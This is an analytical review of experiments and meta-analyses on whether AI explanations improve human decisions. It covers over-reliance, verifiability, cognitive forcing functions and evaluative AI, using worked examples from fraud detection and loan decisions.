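*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that used these measures. Each of 306 people judged ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70% of the time, giving one answer before seeing its advice and another after. One group saw no explanations, another could call up five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and three more got explanations through different chatbots. The switch fraction was 31% without explanations and 57 or 58% with them. RSR was 57% without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with a chatbot built on a large language model. RAIR was higher in all four groups with explanations, but the difference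 was statistically significant for only one chatbot. Accuracy was 62% without explanations and 63 to 67% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

In every group, the average RAIR and RSR added up to less than 100%, which suggests that people switched to the AI's answer more readily when it was wrong than when it was right. The evidence is weak, though, because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's RSR was based on at most three cases.

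*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. People who saw examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature scores, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

The two-step design differs from normal work, where analysts usually see the AI's label together with the case. Having to commit to an answer first may make people think harder or stick to that answer. Experiments that show the case and the label together avoid this problem, but they can only measure how often people's final answers agree with the AI's.

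### How accuracy and over-reliance can rise together

Suppose analysts classify 100 payments as fraudulent or legitimate with the help of an AI that is right about 80 of them. Rejecting a wrong label on a yes-or-no task means giving the right answer, so the scores work out as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 17 |
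| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 + 8 = 78 | 76 + 3 = 79 |
| Over-reliance (wrong labels accepted) | 60% | 85% |
| Under-reliance (right labels rejected) | 12.5% | 5% |

Accuracy rises by one point, but the analysts catch three of the AI's mistakes instead of eight. Both teams also do worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 80. Neither achieves complementary performance, in which a person and an AI do better together than either would alone.

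If people accept right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, the small gain depends on the AI being right more than roughly 77% of the time. If it were right about only 70 payments, the explanations would lower the score from about 73 to 71. A bank that tested its explanations with a good model could therefore make its analysts' decisions worse by keeping the same display after the model had become outdated.

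Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same pattern when 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly. One group saw only its overall verdict, while another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, because the second group accepted more of the correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%). The second group also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), though differences in overriding across the experiment's four groups were not statistically significant. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

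### Which comparison isolates the explanation?

To measure the effect of explanations, a study must give the control group the same advice on the same cases without the explanations. A comparison with people who have no AI mostly measures the effect of the AI's advice. If the analysts in the worked example score 65 without any AI, a researcher could truthfully report that an AI with explanations improved their score by 14 points, even though 13 of those points come from the labels alone.

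Mishra and colleagues' experiment shows why the rest of the display must also stay the same. The 5.1-point gap between their two groups combines the effect of the explanations with that of the separate verdicts. Another group saw only the overall verdict with an explanation, and its accuracy was 63.9%, only 2.1 points above that of the group that saw the verdict alone.

A third comparison, with the AI working alone, shows whether the person adds anything. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI was much more accurate than the people, and no team of a person and the AI did better than the AI alone. The explanations may have helped people judge the advice or just persuaded them to accept more of it.

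### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All the measures so far judge reliance by its outcome, so accepting advice counts as appropriate if the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that identical decisions can get opposite ratings. In their example, two loan applications are the same in every recorded detail, and the AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, the loan officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, although she had no way to tell the applications apart.

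They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's advice when she can expect it to do better than she would, and otherwise decide for herself. An analyst who knows only that the AI labels 80% of payments correctly and that she labels 65% correctly should accept every label. She would score 80, more than either team in the worked example, yet the outcome-graded measure would put her over-reliance at 100%.

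Outcome grading can also give high marks to people who are often wrong. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time when working alone. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise exactly when it is right. They accept its correct answers and sort the rest themselves, so Avery's expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% and Blake's is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%. Both get almost perfect marks for reliance, although Blake is expected to be wrong 45% of the time.

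A strategy based only on past accuracy always picks the same party, either the analyst or the model, so it can never beat the better of the two. To do better, the analyst needs to know something about the particular case, for example that the model does badly with new customers. Grading strategies also suits drone operators, who have to choose a mission before anyone knows how it will go. But to grade a strategy, a researcher must work out what each person could reasonably have expected.

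### Did participants have enough information?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfect reasoner could have found the best answer from what the participants were told. That requires a clear set of choices, a rule for scoring them, and enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. They say many experiments don't meet these requirements.

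Their main example is an imaginary study in which people use an AI's predictions of flight delays to decide whether to book. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each wrong decision will cost them 50 cents. They also see a figure for the AI's "confidence", but the researchers don't explain exactly what it measures or say how often flights are late. Even a perfect reasoner could not calculate from this information the chance that a particular flight will be delayed, so nobody can say which predictions participants should reject. If participants who see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the researchers might conclude, without justification, that explanations cause over-reliance.

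Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of decisions made with AI. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information to identify the best answer, and 3 of the 10 did so in only some of their experimental groups. Only 7 of the 39 analysed decisions by the same rule they had used to reward participants, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee. Participants who earn the same whatever they answer may reasonably decide that checking the AI isn't worth the effort.

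Despite this criticism, if researchers assign people to groups at random and the group with explanations accepts more wrong advice, they can conclude that the explanations caused the increase. But they cannot show that accepting the advice was unreasonable. They could fix this by giving participants either practice cases with the correct answers or the probability that each prediction is right, and by paying them according to the rule used in the analysis.

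Working analysts may rarely have such information either. Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers may want to study decisions made without it, but they think such studies can only describe what people do, not measure how far they fall short.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

When a task is well defined, researchers can calculate how well an ideal user would do and compare real people's performance with that. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to separate two mistakes that the usual measures mix together. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases.

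Suppose an analyst and her software disagree about 40 payments. The software is right on 16 of the 20 online purchases but only 4 of the 20 cash withdrawals. An ideal user would follow it on the purchases and overrule it on the withdrawals, getting 32 right. Always following it would get 20 right, and so would never following it.

The analyst follows the software 30 times and gets 22 right. With 30 follows, she could get at most 26 right, by accepting its answer on all 20 purchases and 10 of the withdrawals. So she loses 6 correct answers by following it too often (32 − 26) and another 4 by choosing the wrong cases (26 − 22). Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the largest possible gain from combining the two judgments, here 32 − 20 = 12.

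Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved people's scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Making people more sceptical of the AI in general would hardly have helped, because they needed a way to tell which of its answers to doubt.

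Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same approach to explanations themselves. They compare three quantities:

- The ceiling is R(case) − R(nothing). R(case) is the expected score of an ideal user who sees the details of each case, and R(nothing) is the score of one who knows only how common each outcome is.
- The room for improvement is R(case) − R(people). R(people) is the score of an ideal user who sees only the decisions that people made without the explanation.
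- The actual gain is B(with) − B(without), the difference in real people's average scores with and without the explanation, given the same AI advice.

The ceiling is the same whichever explanation people see. LIME's bars, for instance, are calculated from the payment and the bank's model, so an ideal user who already had the payment and the model's score would learn nothing from them. Real people may still benefit, because the bars can draw their attention to something they would have missed. But if the ceiling is low, no explanation of this kind can help much, and researchers can find that out before they recruit anyone. The calculation requires cases with known answers and a scoring rule. For text and images, where no two cases are alike, it also requires grouping similar cases, which makes the ceiling an estimate.

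Guo, Ustun and Hullman used this method to re-analyse two earlier studies. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar past reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

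People had more room to improve at spotting fake reviews than at judging whether a review is positive, which helps to explain the difference. They were poor at spotting fakes, and their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of what an ideal user could have gained from the text. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that their decisions did not already reflect. A small pilot study without explanations could have revealed this in advance.

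The hotel study also included heat maps that highlighted words at random. These raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), nearly as much as the real ones, although random highlights cannot help anyone recognise a fake review. The earlier re-analysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues found that always following the AI would have beaten people's performance in almost every version of this experiment, so anything that made people accept more of its advice would have raised their scores. Much of the gain from the real heat maps may also have come from people accepting more advice.

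## Do explanations improve decisions made with AI recommendations?

Explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews more accurately, but barely helped them judge whether book and beer reviews were positive. Results vary this much across the field, so researchers use meta-analysis, which pools many experiments, to estimate the average effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. People made clearly better decisions with an explained AI recommendation than with no help, but only slightly better decisions than with an unexplained one.

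The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted each result to a common scale, the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. In experiments like these, it is mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points. By convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

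| Explained AI advice compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% interval | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| AI advice without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |

Only the second row measures what explanations add, because both of its groups had an AI's advice. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with explanations will outscore a random person from the group without them about 53% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A person with explanations will outscore someone who had no help 64% of the time.

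### What the average covers

Haag included only studies that tested feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples, had a control group, and scored each decision as correct or incorrect. Participants also had to see the explanation while they were deciding, rather than afterwards as training for the next case.

Haag also left out 15 articles in which people predicted the model's output instead of making the decision themselves. This makes the average more relevant to an analyst, because how well people predict a model's output is a poor guide to how well they decide with its help. However, the average does not measure whether explanations help people understand the model. An explanation that leaves decisions unchanged may still help an engineer find a fault in the model.

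Haag excluded another 47 articles because they used within-subject designs, in which the same people work both with and without explanations. What participants learn in one round can affect the next. But these designs need fewer participants, which makes them attractive to researchers who can recruit only a few specialists, so Haag's average may underrepresent professionals.

### Study quality and type of explanation

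Haag rated the studies with a standard checklist for flaws that could distort a result, such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after assignment. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The estimated benefit of adding explanations to AI advice was larger in the weaker studies:

| Risk of bias | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
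| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Haag describes the middle result as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its interval includes zero, which is inconsistent with that p-value. The overall difference between the three groups was significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15).

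The estimate hardly changed when the weak studies were excluded, so the loss of significance matters less than it may seem. With or without those studies, the data are compatible with a very small average benefit and hard to reconcile with a medium one. The trend across the three groups is less certain than the finding that the average benefit is small, because only four studies had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the others in their tasks as well as their quality.

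Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation in a direct test (p = 0.49). The SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the SMD for feature attributions differs significantly from zero, but that doesn't show that they work better than the other types. Haag concludes that the type of explanation has no systematic effect. Nobody has yet shown such an effect, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are too wide to rule it out.

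### Other meta-analyses

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found similar averages across nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People did better with explained advice than with no help, by 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), and better than with unexplained advice, by 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). The second difference, based on 11 comparisons with 999 observations, was not significant.

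The two meta-analyses treat confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, and the comparison with the most weight in their second average tested only such a score, in a task about dog breeds. Haag allowed confidence scores in the groups without explanations. The similar averages suggest that this choice doesn't determine the result, but the two analyses share some of their studies, so they are not independent.

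*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed a broader set of 370 results from 106 experiments, some with AI explanations and some without. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

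Their comparison is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because it compares experiments that gave explanations with others that didn't, and these may also have differed in task difficulty or AI accuracy. Haag compared groups within the same experiments.

A newer result points the other way but has the same weakness. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In these papers, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Their data also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. The systems that gave explanations may have been more useful in other ways. Still, most of the studies that Haag pooled used post hoc explanation methods, so the average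 of 0.09 may not hold for reasons written by current language models. A direct test would give two groups the same answers from the same model and show the reasons to only one group.

### When the AI is about as accurate as its users

An average also can't show how people use explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the experiment on book reviews, beer reviews and law school admission questions. They had noticed that in earlier studies reporting gains from explanations, the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could have raised their scores just by accepting more of its advice. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could get the best score by copying it.

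The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test either judged 50 reviews or answered 20 law school questions. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each one whether they had been right. Those judging reviews also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by simply copying the AI.

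Each group had about 100 people. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The others also saw explanations, in one of three forms:

- Reasons for the AI's answer. On the reviews, these were words highlighted by LIME.
- Reasons for its two most likely answers, so that people also saw the case against its recommendation.
- An adaptive version, which added reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

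No automatic method gave usable reasons for the law questions, so the researchers wrote the reasons using a preparation book. The table gives approximate average accuracy in per cent, mostly as Schemmer and colleagues recorded it.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82 | 87.5 | 58 |
| AI alone | 84 | 84 | 65 |
| Person with AI answer and confidence | 89 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
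| The same, with reasons for the AI's answer | 88 | 92 | 68.5 |
| The same, with reasons for two answers | 87.5 | 91 | 68 |
| The same, with adaptive reasons | 88 | 92 | 70 |

Every group with AI help did better than either the person or the AI alone, but none of the explanations helped significantly more than the confidence score.

Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. On beer reviews and law questions, showing reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because the explanations made its advice more persuasive in both cases. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

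The exception was book reviews, where the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. They did not test this, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

The confidence score was also a hard baseline to beat. The AI was wrong about 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 on which it was least confident, so people could already use the score to tell where most of the errors were likely to be. No group saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have helped people who saw only the answer.

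The adaptive explanations made people more sceptical of low-confidence advice, but this did not significantly raise their accuracy. People needed to know which low-confidence advice to reject, because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews. Someone who rejected all of that advice would have lost 18 correct answers to avoid 7 mistakes.

Participants nevertheless liked the better explanations. In another group working on beer reviews, who saw adaptive highlights chosen by a person, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Average accuracy was about 89.5% with the highlights and 89% with confidence alone.

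### When the AI is wrong half the time

A 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested a much less reliable AI. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received the AI's advice, and 102 of them also saw a SHAP explanation of it. The AI had been 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it misclassified half of the cars. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

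The researchers counted how often each person switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the advice, and how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Across both groups, people made an average of 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones, so the advice reduced their correct decisions by about 0.4 out of 12.

Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with helpful switches (0.039) and harmful ones (0.105), equivalent to about 0.1 more helpful and 0.3 more harmful switches per person. These figures lean towards more acceptance of wrong advice, as do Bansal and colleagues' results on beer reviews and law questions, but with 200 participants neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

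Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that explanations can help people resist bad advice but also encourage the trust that leads them to follow it. They base this on a statistical model of participants' answers to a questionnaire after the task. People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Once the model accounted for these attitudes, finding the AI more transparent was associated with fewer harmful switches.

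This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not the attitudes, and people who had often followed the AI may have justified this afterwards by saying they trusted it. The estimated effect of explanations on harmful switches through perceived transparency is also small. In the model, seeing explanations raised perceived transparency by about 0.38 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of transparency was associated with a net increase of 0.17 standard deviations in harmful switches. Multiplied together, these give an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 harmful switches per person over the 12 cars.

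### Could a small average hide useful cases?

An average effect near zero could combine tasks on which explanations help a lot with others on which they do harm, and a bank only needs them to help its own analysts. Even a small gain may be worth having on a large scale. If explanations really added 0.9 percentage points to accuracy, a bank that made a million such decisions would get 9,000 more of them right. It would have to weigh that gain against the time its analysts took to read the explanations, which Haag's analysis doesn't cover.

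An average effect can hide large differences between studies. A common measure of this variation is I², the share of the variation in results that goes beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. In Haag's comparison of explained and unexplained advice, I² was 50%, so the effect seems to vary. But when Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons, I² fell to 15% and the average was 0.10. The average would have fallen if those five had mostly been large successes. The remaining 63 comparisons look much more like a small effect nearly everywhere than a mixture of large benefits and large harms.

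However, removing unusual results always makes the rest look more alike, and the removed ones may include settings where explanations really did help. I² also doesn't measure how large the differences between studies are. A prediction interval shows this by estimating the range in which the true effect in a new study is likely to lie. Schemmer and colleagues' interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, or from fairly serious harm to a substantial benefit. It is wide partly because it draws on few studies, which are often small. The largest benefit in their data, 1.36, came from a diabetes experiment with about 15 people per group. A rough calculation from Haag's figures, which treats all 68 comparisons as equally precise, gives a narrower range of about −0.35 to 0.5.

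The bank is right that explanations could help on its own task even if the average effect is small. But the same range includes harm, and the bank can't tell which to expect from the type of explanation. In an experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, which Schemmer and colleagues included, people saw the same kind of explanation, a short rule, on two tasks. Compared with people given unexplained advice, those who saw the rules were 3 percentage points more accurate when predicting people's incomes (73% against 70%) and 4 points less accurate when predicting whether defendants would reoffend (60% against 64%). Only the second difference was larger than chance would readily explain. The bank would have to test its own explanations on its own cases, guided by research on when explanations help.

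That test should give separate results for correct and incorrect advice. I² and prediction intervals describe variation between studies, so they cannot detect gains and losses that cancel out within a study, as they did on the beer reviews. If following a wrong recommendation costs the bank far more than rejecting a right one, an explanation could lose the bank money even if it has no effect on average accuracy.

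## When does an explanation help a person catch an AI's mistake?

To reject a wrong recommendation, an analyst needs evidence that it is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer, and Fok and Weld think this is why so many experiments have found little benefit.

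### Checking the answer

The main example is a maze. The AI reports that there is a way through and draws the route. Finding a route through a large maze is slow, but anyone can follow a drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right, however unreliable the AI is in general. NP-complete problems have the same asymmetry. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. No known method finds a solution quickly in every case, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass over the links.

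Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing a loan and shows a chart of feature weights, with a low income and a short credit history counting against the applicant. The loan officer can confirm that the income is low, but she can't tell from the chart whether the applicant would repay. She still has to choose between trusting the software and judging the case herself. Nobody can fully check such a recommendation when making the decision, because whether it is right depends on what happens later.

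The same kind of explanation can help a person check an AI's answer to one question but not to another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, and the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might highlight the praise in the opening lines. A reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

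An explanation may also let a person confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the line passes through a wall, that route is impossible, but there may be another, so the person still has to solve the maze. An explanation can also help without fully verifying the answer. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the route would still save enough effort to be useful. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, they expect that a route to one exit would hardly help, but the shortest routes to all three would. They did not test these conjectures.

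Feature weights can expose a mistake if they are absurd, for example when a lung cancer classifier bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps, because the explanation for a wrong answer is often believable, and the explanation for a right answer is sometimes bad, which may lead the person to reject good advice.

They argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the person can check the answer. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer repairing the model, or to anyone trying to learn its strengths and weaknesses over time.

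As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow checking, and people with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In another three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI achieved complementary performance both with and without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed checking, and people and the AI achieved complementary performance. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public. An experiment that makes checking easier or harder is a better test.

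### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They start from the idea that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. A person can accept the answer, which takes no effort, solve the task alone, or verify the AI's answer. An explanation matters only if it makes verifying the answer much easier than solving the task alone.

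A simplified version of this trade-off, for a person whose checks always lead to the right answer, is that checking pays when

(1 − a) · b > c

where a is the share of answers the AI gets right, b is the reward for a correct answer and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent, and a sensible person will hardly bother.

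In the experiments, people recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route in its explanation went through a wall. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

| What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a drawn route | 340 | The route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in the smaller ones |
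| Drawn route or written directions ("left, left, up") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Less over-reliance with the drawn route |
| How obvious the AI's error was | 286, all but 31 from the first two | No over-reliance when the line turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Reward of 1 cent or 50 cents per maze | 114 | Less over-reliance at 50 cents |
| Pay that people would give up for an easier task | 76 | They valued drawn routes more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more than written directions |

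The finding that drawn routes reduce over-reliance in large mazes is well supported, since it appeared again in the experiment on rewards. Whether the benefit grows with difficulty is less certain. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the estimated reduction was 0.16 in small mazes (95% interval −1.68 to 2.17), 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 1.74 in large ones (0.89 to 2.76), but these intervals overlap widely.

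Written directions gave the same route as the drawn line, but people who got them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. An explanation that someone could check is therefore of little use if checking takes too long. This may be why the reasons given with Bansal and colleagues' law school questions didn't help, since reading an argument takes about as much effort as answering the question.

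The blue line reduced over-reliance to zero, but only 15 people saw it. The line is also an unusual kind of help, because software that can mark where its own route crosses a wall has already detected the mistake and could have withheld the answer.

### Hard to solve and hard to check

Butz and colleagues (2024) at LMU Munich found what looks like the opposite pattern in an online experiment with 200 people. Feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when decisions were easy, but the effect disappeared as decisions became harder.

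The two results are compatible if the kind of explanation matters. A route drawn through a maze contains everything a person needs to check it, so it saves the most effort when the maze is hardest to solve. To check a list of influential features, a person has to compare it with what they already know about the case. They will notice features that point the wrong way in a case they find easy, but have nothing to compare them with in a case they find hard. Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, likewise stress that reliance depends on how people reconcile the AI's information with their own intuition. Most of the analyst's difficult payments are more like the hard decisions in Munich than like large mazes.

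An alternative is to give people information about the case itself. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) had 180 people decide whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Everyone saw six charts of the planned descent, shaded to show safe, risky and dangerous values. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather.

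People who got no further help got about 70% of their final decisions right. The figure was about 80% both for people who also got a one-sentence explanation naming the charts behind the AI's advice and for people who instead saw the position, weather and entry angle. Those who saw only the explanation deferred to the AI slightly more, while those who saw the conditions were better at identifying when it failed. Both kinds of help gave people something to check, since the explanation referred to charts on the same screen. The comparison is imperfect because Srivastava and Feigh took the data for two of their four groups from earlier experiments.

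### Making people think first

Another approach leaves the explanation alone and makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They tested three designs:

- The person answers first, then sees the AI's advice and may change the answer.
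- The advice appears only after a 30-second wait.
- The advice appears only if the person clicks a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often (in per cent) people picked the right ingredient to remove and how often they accepted the AI's wrong choice.

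| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64 | 48 |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but they still caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who never saw its advice. It also didn't improve accuracy over all meals. These averages imply that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72% without it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

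The delay would add more than an hour and a half to a day of two hundred payments. The evidence that people like the forcing designs less is mixed. Participants found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance). The evidence for the often-cited conflict between liking and effectiveness is mainly a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the meals it got wrong.

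de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested a different form of forcing, in which people saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations again reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, although results varied with the difficulty of the task.

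Forcing did not work as well when people had to write a reply based on a document. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who first had to write their own version used less of the AI's text, but this did not offset the harm the AI's invented content did to the quality of their replies. Too much friction can also increase mental load and worsen performance, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

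Researchers have mostly tested these methods in single sessions (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*), so it is unclear whether the benefits last. An analyst who meets the same delay two hundred times a day may stop using the time to think about the decision.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller goes further and proposes that the AI need not recommend anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he describes "evaluative AI", which can rule out unlikely options and then provides evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". An evaluative system for skin diagnosis might offer melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis as possibilities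 and list the signs for and against each, so the doctor has no single answer to accept.

One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how often a fact e occurs when a hypothesis h is true and when it is false:

W(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Suppose 30% of fraudulent payments go to a new merchant, but only 10% of legitimate ones do. A new merchant then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of fraud. If 20% of fraudulent payments and 60% of legitimate ones come from the customer's usual device, the use of that device has a weight of about −1.1. The analyst would see one fact that suggests fraud and one that suggests a legitimate payment, and would have to decide how to interpret them together.

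Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to under-rely on the AI than those who got a recommendation.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), by a second team, did not find the same benefit. People saw evidence only when they asked for it, they made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. Miller's proposal included letting people choose what to examine, but Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning implies that people will not look at evidence if the effort seems to outweigh the benefit. Fok and Weld treat evaluative AI as a form of cognitive forcing and expect it, like other forms, to slow people down,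 require more effort and leave them less satisfied. With one favourable result and one null result, the advantage of evaluative AI is still unproven.

### Explanations in conversation

An analyst might also find the relevant evidence more easily if she could ask for it. The loan experiment by He and colleagues tested this by comparing a dashboard with chatbots. Both offered the same five kinds of explanation: the general effect of a feature, SHAP scores, counterfactuals, the result for an altered application, and the steps of a decision tree. The explanations made people follow more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

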